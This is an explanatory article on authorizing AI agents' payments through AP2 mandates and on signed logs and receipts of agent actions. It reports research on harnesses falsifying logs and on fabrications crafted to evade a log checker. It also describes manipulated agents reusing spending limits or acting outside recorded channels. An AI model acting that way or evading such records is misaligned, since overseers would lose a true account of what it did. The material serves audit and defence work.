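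3. A trusted surface shows the drafts to Falk. This is a screen, such as a wallet app, that all parties trust to ask for her consent, and it must not contain a language model. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details. This company checks the mandate and issues a payment token for the purchase.
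5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller. The seller compares the hash with its current checkout and asks its payment processor to collect the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt with the hash of the mandate they accepted.

If the agent swaps the tickets for worse ones after Falk confirms, the new checkout has a different hash, so the seller must reject the mandate.

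The hash in the Payment Mandate also protects Falk's privacy, since the card network can see that she paid $190 but not for what. AP2 relies on random data in the seller's signature, which is part of the hashed checkout, to stop the network from guessing the cart and comparing hashes. Ed25519 adds no such randomness, so someone who ordered the same cart from the same seller might get the same hash. The specification therefore rules out Ed25519 for signing checkouts, although the security page allows it if the seller adds random bytes.

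When the buyer is present, this procedure adds fairly little to an ordinary online purchase. AP2 itself says that the seller's usual checkout page can often replace all of it.

### The bank's credential and the agent company's word

A seller who receives Falk's mandate needs a reason to believe that the signature is hers. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two kinds of proof.

The stronger one is a user credential. For instance, a bank issues Falk a digital card credential that names a public key. Her wallet holds the matching private key and uses it to sign the mandates. The seller checks the bank's signature on the credential and the wallet's signature on the mandate. It also has to trust the bank to accept only wallets that ask for consent. One credential works with many agents, so the seller doesn't need to know the company behind each agent.

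With the other kind of proof, the company that provides the agent signs for Falk. Its app shows her the mandate, she presses a button, and the company's server signs with the company's own key. The seller keeps a list of the agent companies it trusts. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers orders between agents and shops, and its *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds AP2 to it. Under the extension, the seller in this case trusts that the agent company's signature implies the user's consent.

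This is much weaker evidence, although sellers receive mandates in the same format. An attacker could forge approvals for every customer by breaking into one server, whereas under the first arrangement they would have to get into each customer's wallet. The company could also sign without asking, through a software fault or on purpose, and Falk would have no key of her own with which to contradict it. AP2's documents make the difference hard to see, because they label the signing key "user_sk", for the user's secret key, even when it belongs to the agent's company. AP2's sample mandate of this kind names the company as issuer and doesn't name a user.

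AP2 requires the company to keep its signing key away from the agent, so that a manipulated agent cannot approve its own purchases. A seller cannot tell from the mandate whether the company has done so. The signature is the company's own record that somebody clicked. Because the company also runs the agent, the signature is not an independent record that permission was granted (see "Signed logs of agent actions and what they leave out").

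### Two tickets for at most $200

Now suppose that the tickets go on sale at three in the morning. Falk tells her agent to buy two for no more than $200 in total, and goes to bed. Before that, she approves two open mandates on the trusted surface. In simplified form, with invented hashes cut to eight characters, they look like this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
  items       2 tickets, from block C or block D
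  seller      Example Tickets
  agent key   5b7d20e9
OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
  amount      at most 20000, USD
  payee       Example Tickets
  belongs to  open Checkout Mandate e80c4f17
  agent key   5b7d20e9
```

AP2 amounts are in cents, so 20000 is $200. Both mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. The mandates should also expire as soon as the task allows. AP2's samples are valid for one hour, which would be too short for Falk.

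At three o'clock the agent assembles a cart and gets a signed checkout from the seller. It then writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Each closed mandate contains the hash of the corresponding open mandate, and the agent submits the two together. A verifier follows the signatures from the bank to Falk's wallet, from the wallet to the agent's key, and from that key to this cart. Then it compares the cart with the limits.

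No single party makes the whole comparison:

| Party | What it has to check | Two tickets for $190 | Two tickets for $208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | Signatures, payee, amount | Accepts and issues a token | Refuses, because 20800 is more than 20000 |
| Seller | Signatures, its own checkout, seller, items and quantity | Accepts | Would accept, because it doesn't see the price limit |
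| Payment processor | That the token fits this checkout | Accepts | Receives no token |

Only the Payment Mandate contains the price limit, and the seller checks the Checkout Mandate. This keeps the limit from the seller, who could otherwise ask Falk for the full $200 he would pay. The first version of AP2 had no such protection. In its concert example, the seller receives the buyer's signed intent, which includes a budget of $1,000.

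After refusing the $208 purchase, the credential provider can ask for Falk to come back. She then sees the exact cart and can approve it herself with closed mandates, as in the first example. A seller can also ask for her to come back if it isn't sure what she wants.

The credential provider sees only the hash of the checkout, so a manipulated agent could write $190 into the Payment Mandate for a cart that costs $208. Falk would still be safe, because the token covers only $190. The seller would be $18 short, and it or its processor would have to notice that the payment doesn't match the cart's total.

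Hashes also hide the choices that Falk's agent doesn't use. If she had allowed five sellers, the mandate would contain a hash for each, and the agent would reveal only the name of the seller it buys from.

### Reused limits and unclear units

AP2's security page says that the limits strictly bound the worst case if an attacker takes over the agent. Falk would then lose at most $200. But an agent could ask the seller for two checkouts of $190 each and sign closed mandates for both under the same open mandates. Each purchase would be within the limit, but together they would cost $380.

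AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. The agent's company has to enforce this with ordinary code that guards the signing key, because the language model might be the attacker. The credential provider could catch the second purchase, since it sees both, but AP2 permits it to reject overlapping mandates without requiring it to. Requiring this check would turn the per-purchase limit into a limit on the total. AP2 has a separate budget rule for repeated purchases, which requires somebody to keep a running total.

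A more mundane weakness is that the signer and the verifier can read an amount differently. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. A longer example on the same page allows at most 20000 for a purchase of 19900, or $199. For the budget rule, the page uses 1000.00 and doesn't state the unit. If a credential provider took Falk's 20000 for dollars, it would approve a purchase a hundred times larger than she intended. Every signature would still be valid, because the number itself hadn't changed.

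### Work at the FIDO Alliance and use in 2026

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups are developing it into a standard. The alliance also received Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how the agent, the shop and the payment companies pass consent along, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. A Verifiable Intent credential, which also works without AP2, links the user to a key, states the limits of the agent's authority, and gives the shop and the bank different views of the same approval.

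The two overlap, since an AP2 mandate is already a signed credential with limits and hidden fields. A common format would help most when a bank has to judge a purchase that began under another company's protocol. Kaushik expects consistent evidence of "what the user actually approved", but a signature can provide that only if the user saw the terms signed with the key. He also says the link between user and key is "often" based on authentication on a device, so it may sometimes depend on something weaker.

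AP2 seems to be much better documented than used. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, its sample agents run with simulated payment companies, and purchases by truly independent agents are expected in "the near future". When people buy through Google's Gemini or its AI search mode, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) connects them directly with the shop, and AP2 is an optional addition for purchases made in the buyer's absence. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, from the version dated 25 August 2026, still supports the mandates under a new technical name, which is evidence of continued development but not that shops have switched the feature on.

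### Keys in hardware and the tap on a YubiKey

Malicious software can copy a private key stored in an ordinary file. A hardware-held key avoids this because a chip creates the key and makes each signature without releasing the key. An attacker on the same computer can still send the chip something to sign, so many devices require a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch before signing.

Under the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), buyers were usually expected to sign with a hardware-backed key on their own device. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an outside analysis of that version, also recommended hardware-backed keys, partly to guard against forged mandates. The current version mentions hardware-attested keys and passkeys only as other possible models, so the written specification is now less strict on this point.

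A passkey is a key pair for one website. To log a user in, the site sends a random value called a challenge, and the user's device signs it after a fingerprint or PIN check. A shop could use the hash of a mandate as the challenge, which would tie the signature to that mandate. But the device would show Falk only the name of the site, and she would have to trust the web page to show the right tickets and price. With Secure Payment Confirmation, a related web standard, the browser itself shows the payee and the amount and includes them in the data that the key signs.

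IBM has designed a similar approval step for workplaces with the login company Auth0 and with Yubico, maker of a small security key called the YubiKey. An agent built on IBM's watsonx.ai proposes an action, and a program compares it with the company's rules. Routine actions go ahead. For a risky one, Auth0 sends the responsible person a request over a separate channel, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, that person also has to tap a YubiKey.

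The separate channel and the tap are improvements over a button in the agent's own chat window, because a manipulated agent cannot press a physical key. On its own, a tap shows only that somebody touched the key, though IBM says it provides clear proof that a specific, verified human authorised the action. A PIN makes it more likely that the owner touched the key. A typical YubiKey has no screen, so the text about Vendor X appears on a phone or computer. IBM doesn't specify whether the key signs the transfer details or only a login challenge. To serve as evidence, the signature has to cover a hash of the transfer order, and the payment system has to refuse any order with a different hash.

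### Several approvers and the Bybit theft

A company can also require several people to sign. With approval by m of n, there are n authorised keys and an action needs valid signatures from at least m of them. The two reviewers who sign a policy file are a simple case. Suppose that a payment needs two of three keys, and that each key has a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves obtain at least two is

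3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single key. The company can also keep paying its bills if one person loses a key. AP2 has no standard limit that demands a second approver. A company could define one, but a verifier that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat the mandate as failing.

The calculation depends on independence, which was missing when thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The FBI confirmed the amount a few days later and blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction, and they signed with hardware devices.

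Without stealing any of these keys, the thieves altered the web page of Safe, the wallet software in which Bybit's staff prepared and reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the signing devices received a transaction that would replace the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves. The devices displayed this transaction in a technical form that the signers couldn't easily interpret. Each of them approved it, which gave it enough valid signatures to run on the blockchain, and the thieves emptied the wallet.

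More signers would not have helped, because every signer saw the same altered page. In the calculation above, this is a single event that compromises all the approvals at once. If it has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, the yearly risk is at least 1 percent, however many keys the wallet requires.

### Displaying what the key signs

In the Bybit case the signers consented to what they saw, while their keys signed what they received. Let T be the bytes that the key signs and D a description from somewhere else, such as a web page. The unsafe and the safe procedure are:

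```
unsafe:  show(D)            then sign(T)
safe:    show(readable(T))  then sign(T)
```

Here "readable" is a program that turns the bytes into words. Under the safe procedure, the device that holds the key runs this program on the bytes it is about to sign, so an attacker who controls the web page can't choose what the person reads. The program must show everything that affects the result, and if it can't, the device must refuse to sign. Bybit's devices had the right bytes but didn't show them in a form that would have alarmed the signers.

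This requirement is easy to meet for two tickets but harder for long texts. Ruth Hallam's approval covers the hash of a twelve-page report, which is too long for a small signing device to display in full. She could read the report on a second computer that the company's server doesn't control, calculate its hash there, and compare it with the hash on her signing device. If the signing program only shows her a hash next to a preview from the server, she can't tell whether the preview matches what she is signing, which was also the problem for Bybit's staff.

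AP2 meets part of the requirement. The trusted surface must show the buyer the content of the mandates and then sign them, and because it contains no language model, a prompt can't manipulate it into displaying something else. This protects against a confused agent, but not against an intruder who changes the surface's code, as happened with Safe's web page.

AP2's example of a request to a wallet also separates the display from the mandates. One object contains the text for the confirmation screen, which offers a rabbit for "USD 150.00", and another contains the mandates to be signed, with the amount given in cents as 15000. The agent assembles the request, so an attacker who controlled the agent could leave the text at $150 and write 95000 into the mandate. A carefully designed wallet would detect the mismatch or build the text from the mandates itself. This is only an example, and the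 general rule that the surface must show the mandate's content would forbid the mismatch, but the page doesn't include a step in which the wallet compares the two. The wallet signs both objects, so an investigator who had the text could prove the deception afterwards.

A similar gap arises when an open mandate contains hashes in place of the permitted items and sellers, because the request's field for the matching plain text is optional. If that text is missing, the wallet should refuse to sign, because Falk would otherwise be approving a seller that neither she nor the wallet can identify.

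When the agent's company signs for the buyer, the approval requirement depends entirely on trust in that company. Its app displays the purchase and its server holds the signing key, so anyone who takes control of both can show the buyer one purchase and sign another.

AP2's open mandates offer one protection that Bybit lacked. A person can approve limits in advance, and a different party checks every later transaction against them. If Bybit's wallet had enforced a signed rule that allowed only transfers to a few listed addresses, it would have rejected an order to replace its control program, whatever the signers' screens showed. The attackers would have had to tamper with the display earlier, when the signers approved the rule. Neither measure helps with people who approve without reading (see "Who signs for code written by AI").

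### Tickets within the limits that the buyer did not want

Suppose Falk asked for a good view, but her agent buys two tickets in block D for $190 and both seats are behind a pillar. Every check still passes, because the seller, the number of tickets, the block and the price are all within the limits she approved.

In a dispute, an investigator first repeats the checks on both mandates, recomputes the hash of the checkout, and confirms that the receipts refer to these mandates. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. How strongly this evidence points to one party depends on what went wrong:

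| What happened | What the mandates show | Whom the evidence points to |
|---|---|---|
| Falk approved a cart with tickets for the wrong day | Closed mandates with her signature | Falk |
| The agent paid $208 and nobody stopped it | An amount above the signed limit | The party that should have refused the payment |
| The agent bought the seats behind the pillar | A purchase within all the limits | Nobody |
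| The agent's company signed without asking Falk | Mandates that look valid | Nobody, until someone examines the company's own records |

AP2 does not specify who bears the loss when a purchase is disputed. The first version included a table of evidence for common disputes, including a wrong item that the user approved and one that broke the user's limits, but it presented the table as a guide and left liability to the rules of each payment network. The table didn't cover a wrong choice within the limits. Falk will probably bear the loss on the seats behind the pillar unless the seller gives refunds, since the seller delivered what the signed mandate allowed. The seller's signed checkout can include a return policy, such as the 30-day policy in AP2's sample for a pair of shoes, but concert tickets often come without one.

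Falk might have a better claim against the agent's company, because the agent ignored her request for a good view. The first version of AP2 would have helped her. It said that a real person or company should answer for nearly all losses, except where the agent got a decisive choice wrong. Its Intent Mandate also had a field for the agent's plain-language understanding of the request, so she could have shown a signed record that she wanted to see the stage. The current version replaces this with limits that a program can check, such as a list of item numbers, and has no standard field for the original request. This makes the checks more reliable, but it removes the evidence that matters most when the agent keeps to the limits and still gets the purchase wrong. AP2 allows additional fields, so a wallet could include her words next to the limits.

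Falk may not have the mandates. AP2 lists the agent and the seller as possible sources for the Checkout Mandate, and the agent and the payment companies for the Payment Mandate. The buyer is on neither list, and AP2 doesn't set how long anyone must keep these records or how she can obtain them. If her wallet saved a copy of everything it signed, along with the receipts, she could make her case without first requesting records from the company she is complaining about.

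## Signed logs of agent actions and what they leave out

A payment mandate covers one purchase, but an office agent may read hundreds of files and send dozens of emails in a week, and its owner usually learns of these actions from a log. AI agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, and investigators relied partly on agent logs, only some of which they could recover, according to an interview in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Several projects now sign such logs or link their entries in a hash chain so that outsiders can rely on them. These measures protect existing entries, but they can't ensure that the software records every action or records it accurately.

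### The fields of an action receipt

A receipt is a signed record of one output or action, for readers who weren't there. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a receipt for an agent's action must contain. An AARM system sits between the agent and its tools. It checks each action against the company's policy before the action happens, then allows it, blocks it, changes it, holds it for a person's approval or postpones it until more information is available. It must write a receipt in every case, so the receipts also show what the agent tried to do and couldn't.

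The examples in this table adapt a case from Zhao, in which a firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them:

| Part of the receipt | Required content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters, time | Email, send, to an outside lawyer, attachment 9f2c…e1, 10:02:14 |
| Context | Session number and what has happened in the session so far | The agent has read the folder |
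| Identity | Person, service account, agent and their privileges | User Alvarez, the firm's mail account, document agent |
| Decision | Result, matching policy, reason | Allowed under policy P-7 |
| Approval, if needed | Who decided what, and when | Alvarez approved at 10:02:11 |
| Outcome | Result or error | Sent |
| Signature | Over the canonical form of all this | Ed25519 |

If the system postpones an action, the receipt must also give the reason, and a second receipt must record the outcome. The specification permits two signature types besides Ed25519 and requires public keys that verifiers can use offline.

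Errico calls the receipts tamper-evident but doesn't require a link between them. The paper recommends a hash chain for the session's context and lists chained storage of receipts as a topic for future research. A company that meets only the minimum requirements could therefore delete a whole receipt, and the others would still pass verification.

AARM assumes that the model, the agent's software and everything the agent reads may be compromised, but that the AARM system itself is not. This is sensible if the danger is a web page with hidden instructions. It doesn't help an outsider who suspects the company, because the company runs the AARM system and holds its signing key.

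What the receipts cover also depends on where the system runs:

| Position | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | Every call through the gateway, with its parameters | Direct web requests, database connections and shell commands |
| Inside the agent's software | Also the user's request, the conversation and the agent's reasoning | Calls through code that nobody connected to the recorder |
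| Operating system | Every file access, program start and network connection | The meaning of an action, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| The agent vendor's servers | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor leaves out |

Errico therefore recommends combining several positions. Errico's *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* announced the transfer of the specification in April 2026, and a working group at the Alliance is developing it further.

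### Deleted entries and entries that nobody wrote

Developers can add simpler recorders to their agents. Brian Kuan's halo-record is a small Python package that keeps a hash chain with one line for each action. It stores hashes and a redacted summary instead of the full arguments, which keeps most confidential text out of the log. Anyone can verify the chain without a key. Asqav, another Python package, has each action signed with ML-DSA-65, the quantum-resistant scheme, and adds a timestamp from an outside service.

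João André Gomes Marques, who wrote Asqav, says in Help Net Security's *Asqav* that if someone tries to omit an entry, "the chain breaks and verification fails". A short log shows when this is true. Suppose that an agent reads a folder (a1), emails a document to a newspaper (a2) and emails another to a lawyer (a3). With the notation from the first section, the full log and a log without the second action are:

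```
full log          without a2
c1 = H(c0 ‖ a1)   c1 = H(c0 ‖ a1)
c2 = H(c1 ‖ a2)   d2 = H(c1 ‖ a3)
c3 = H(c2 ‖ a3)
```

Both chains pass verification. If the recorder never received a2, perhaps because the developer forgot to connect the email tool, it linked a3 to a1, leaving no gap in the log for a verifier to find.

If the recorder did write a2 and someone removed it later, whether the removal can be detected depends on who can rebuild the chain. With halo-record, the operator can recompute the remaining hashes and produce the right-hand log. *halo record* promises that any party can verify, without trusting whoever produced the log, that it was never altered. This holds only if a witness outside the operator's control has stored the number of entries and the latest hash. A witness with the values 3 and c3 would expose the shorter log. If the witness collects these values once an hour,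 the operator can still remove an entry added since the last collection without being noticed.

Removing a receipt is harder with Asqav because the signing happens on the project's server, as Asqav's *AI agent governance* explains. The receipt for a3 contains the hash of the receipt for a2, so removing a2 breaks the chain, and the customer can't repair it by signing a3 again with the old date. Marques is right about this case. But if the customer removes the last few receipts from an exported log, the rest still form a valid chain, and an auditor has to find out from somebody else how many there should be.

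Asqav offers three levels of control. At the strongest, the agent can use its tools only through a server that checks the policy and signs the decision before the agent acts. The agent could then act without a receipt only if it had another route to the tool. At the weakest, the agent's own software requests a signature for each action. The project makes its claim about omitted entries for this level, where software that never requests a signature leaves no trace.

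Several people have submitted similar formats to the IETF as drafts. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) acknowledges that hash chains, Ed25519 signatures and offline verification are common to much of this work. One earlier draft makes the link between receipts optional, while Marques's draft requires it. A shared format would let one program verify logs from many vendors, but a chain in any of these formats would still not show actions that nobody recorded.

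### Twenty-eight false logs with valid chains

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software that records an agent's actions is unreliable. The recorder is usually the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct is not proof of what it did.

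The audit first checked sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider can verify without trusting the harness. None had one. Three had an append-only log written by the harness alone, and the other thirteen had nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each. A second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 ratings and also found no log that an outsider could verify. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one, so it rests on the two models' reading of the code. Claude Code was not included because its source code isn't public.

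The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made aider falsify the log in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as expected, because a harness that writes a false entry computes a correct hash of it.

Logs also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requested three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, then saved a log that omitted both the reply and the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Such a log can mislead even though every line in it is true. Dai and colleagues found 33 logs that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered logs from five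 harnesses, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

### How often readers notice a changed log

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses work on 14 programming tasks and took 115 of the resulting logs. In a copy of each they removed, changed or added one item, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. They used these changes only after a strong model, with the original and the copy side by side, had failed to pick out the altered one more often than chance. The readers then saw one log at a time, either the original or the copy:

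| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detects 85 percent of false logs, but most of its warnings to an auditor could still be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 logs are false. Gemini would flag 85 of these along with 378 accurate logs, so only 18 percent of its warnings would be right. Claude would flag 49 false logs and 45 accurate ones, and miss 51 false ones.

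These figures apply to careful changes, and a clumsy forgery would be easier to spot. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, so professional auditors might do better. Claude was also in an unusual position, because it read logs of runs that the same model had driven.

The models were no better at noticing a missing reply in the logs from the 28 false runs. Asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude did flag all 14 logs with an invented sentence. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those, the same number as among the faithful logs, so its warnings did not help identify the logs with invented sentences.

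Logs are still very useful for finding out what went wrong. With the log, the three models correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with at most 17 percent from the finished code alone. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Claude labelled 87 percent of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found 69 percent. The figures were 96 and 41 percent for Gemini, and 94 and 48 percent for DeepSeek. The mechanical check also overcounted, because it included tool results that the harness had filed itself.

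### A second log outside the harness

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder at these two points. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't write to this second log. Software then compares it with the harness's own log to find items the harness omitted, which appear only in the second log, and items it invented or altered, which appear only in its own.

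The comparison needs a rule for splitting each log format into items, and a list of exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself. A list that someone adjusts after seeing the results can make any method look good, so the most convincing tests are those with rules fixed in advance:

| Test | False logs reported | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 runs in which aider wrote falsely | 28 of 28 | Not reported |
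| Runs with DeepSeek, part of the exceptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 with only the original exceptions) |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The zero in the third row refers to the search for invented or altered items. The search for omissions found tool calls missing from 15 of those 84 logs, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped them. "Unaltered" means only that the researchers had not changed the logs.

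Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the second log and asked it to insert fabrications that would go undetected. The original check caught all 65 attempts with new wording but accepted 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log. After a one-line fix, the check caught all 50 attempts in a second round. But the fixed version also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness, while the original had flagged none of them.

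A harness can pass false results to the model as well as to the reader. In one experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in both the harness's log and the record of model traffic, which was part of a second log. The other part of the second log recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the test passed. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

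The method doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. A run's last tool result never goes back to the model, so the second log contains only its exit code, and one of the two alterations the method missed was to a result like this. All the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and deliberate false writing was tested only with aider. An agent that works for days and uses dozens of online services would be harder to cover. The second log was also 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked.

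More important for outsiders, Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the second recorder is honest. As a partial check, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and these matched the second log byte for byte. The operator can't rewrite those copies, but they cover only the traffic with the model and exist only if the provider keeps them.

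### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Companies rarely make claims about individual log entries. They say that every action of a certain kind followed a rule, for instance that a person approves every external email. Zhao sorts such claims into three verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence covers every action in question, and each one followed the rule.
- Contradicted: at least one authenticated action broke the rule.
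- Undecidable: the records settle neither. The auditor should then name the missing record.

A log that only the audited party writes cannot establish that an agent took no unauthorized actions. The proof compares two histories in which the agent sends emails a and b with permission. In the second, it also sends email c without permission and leaves it out of the log, so the two logs are identical.

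| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with permission | a, b | a, b |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| "Every email had permission" | True | False |

An auditor who sees only the log has the same evidence in both histories and must reach the same verdict. That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong in the second history, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in the first, so it must be "undecidable". This holds for a log of any length, because there could always be another violation that the agent didn't record. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses' checkpoints don't change the result, since they cover the same entries in both histories.

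By contrast, a single violation contradicts the claim, even if the other actions are unaccounted for. Showing that an action lacked permission, however, requires a complete list of permissions for the period.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent parties accurately record what passes through their systems. Aider's invented sentences show that the first assumption can fail. The negative result still holds, because allowing invented entries only adds possible histories. Contradictions become less certain if they depend on an entry in the party's own log, although few companies would invent evidence against themselves.

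### The emails of March 2026

Zhao applies the three verdicts to an invented case about the document agent. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". This doesn't specify a period, a rule or a record, so an auditor and the firm first agree on the narrower claim that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, the firm's authorisation server must issue a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

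Three systems keep relevant logs: the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway that every external email has to pass. The evidence leads to different findings:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree on recipient and attachment, and the grant came first | This email met the policy |
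| Email tx-23: a click on "confirm" in the agent's log, a delivery in the gateway's log, no grant in the server's complete log | A violation, so the claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31: no grant in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log has three emails, the gateway's log has four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

On 6 March the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, and the agent then sent a document to a press address in email tx-23. The agent's own software wrote the log entry, and a manipulated or faulty agent could write it without any click, so the entry does not prove human approval, though the firm could present it that way. The entry also has no grant that ties the confirmation to this recipient and this attachment. According to an IETF draft on agent identity, which Zhao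 quotes, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Payment mandates have the same weakness when an agent's company signs them after a customer presses a button in its app.

The claim fails because the policy requires a grant and the server's log has none. Alvarez may still have clicked to approve sending the document, and meant it. If the server had lost its log for that afternoon, as it did for tx-31, the missing grant would prove nothing and the auditor would have to call tx-23 undecidable too.

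The log's valid signature doesn't explain why the fourth email is missing from it. The agent may have sent the email by a route that bypasses the log, somebody may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same mail account. The gateway could settle the question in future by recording which program submitted each email. For March, the auditor can report only that the signed log and the gateway's records don't match.

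Under P-7, one grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person doesn't have to approve each email separately. This concession is sensible because people approve nearly all of a coding agent's permission prompts, but neither a grant nor a click shows what the person understood. The case is a teaching example, and Zhao hasn't tested how reliably auditors reach the right verdict with the method. One could test this by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the evidence and counting the auditors' wrong verdicts.

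### Gateways, authorisation servers and witnesses

Each proposed remedy adds a record with a different writer, and it answers a different question:

| Additional record | What it helps to establish | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Whether an action took place | That every such action has to pass the gateway, and that its log is accurate |
| Authorisation server's log | Whether someone approved these details beforehand | That the log is complete and that the account holder was the one signed in |
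| Witness's checkpoint | Whether entries have changed since a certain time | That the witness doesn't cooperate with the log's operator |
| Receipt from the service that the agent called | What that service received and did | That the service is honest and issues a receipt for every call |

The firm needs both the gateway's log and the authorisation server's log. The gateway's log can reveal an email that the agent didn't record, but it doesn't show whether anybody approved it. The authorisation server's log records approvals but not emails sent without one. A witness protects both logs against later changes, but it would have countersigned a log that lacked the fourth email.

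Zhao recommends that guidance require a second writer for every kind of consequential action and regular comparisons between the two records. If the gateway also checks the grant before delivery, it can stop an email like tx-23 instead of only recording it.

Zhao counts the gateway and the authorisation server as independent because other teams in the firm run them. This is enough if the suspect is the agent or the team responsible for it, but not if a client suspects the firm's management, which can give orders to all three teams. An enclave could protect a recorder from management, though it would still record only the actions that reach it. Duddu and colleagues' KNOX design uses an enclave to record agents' actions as well as model answers.

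### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent calls should write the receipts. A mail provider would sign for the emails it accepted, and a database company for the queries it ran. The agent and its operator never hold these signing keys. In his protocol, called Sello, a receipt comes about as follows:

1. The agent's owner receives an access token for the agent. The token's issuer signs it together with the owner's public encryption key, so the agent can't substitute another key.
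2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service.
3. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes down the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts this record for the owner, signs it with its own Ed25519 key and sends it to a public log with witnesses.
5. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

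Strangers can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token, but not what the agent did. If a service's key is stolen, verifiers go by when the log accepted a receipt, not the date inside it. Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop with a simulated log, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check it.

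A manipulated agent can't forge these receipts, but it can choose a service that doesn't issue any. The owner then sees an empty log and can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. Signatures from outsiders therefore don't remove Zhao's problem of the two histories. The firm would also have to allow connections only to services that issue receipts, much as Dai and colleagues forced all traffic through their recorder.

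The search in step 5 can also hide receipts. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten pass every check, because an inclusion proof confirms that a receipt is in the log but not that the search returned every match. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log, or have services use several logs and query them all. A service can also conspire with the agent's operator and sign a receipt for a call that never happened. Figuera's only defence against this is that a real task usually involves several services, so a single receipt with no support from other services should arouse suspicion.

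He compares Sello with seven other designs and concludes that the receiving service signs in none of them. This seems too strict, because by his own account the tool's server in one of the seven, Signet, signs its responses with its own key. In most of the others, the agent's platform or the operator's gateway signs, so the outsider again depends on the operator.

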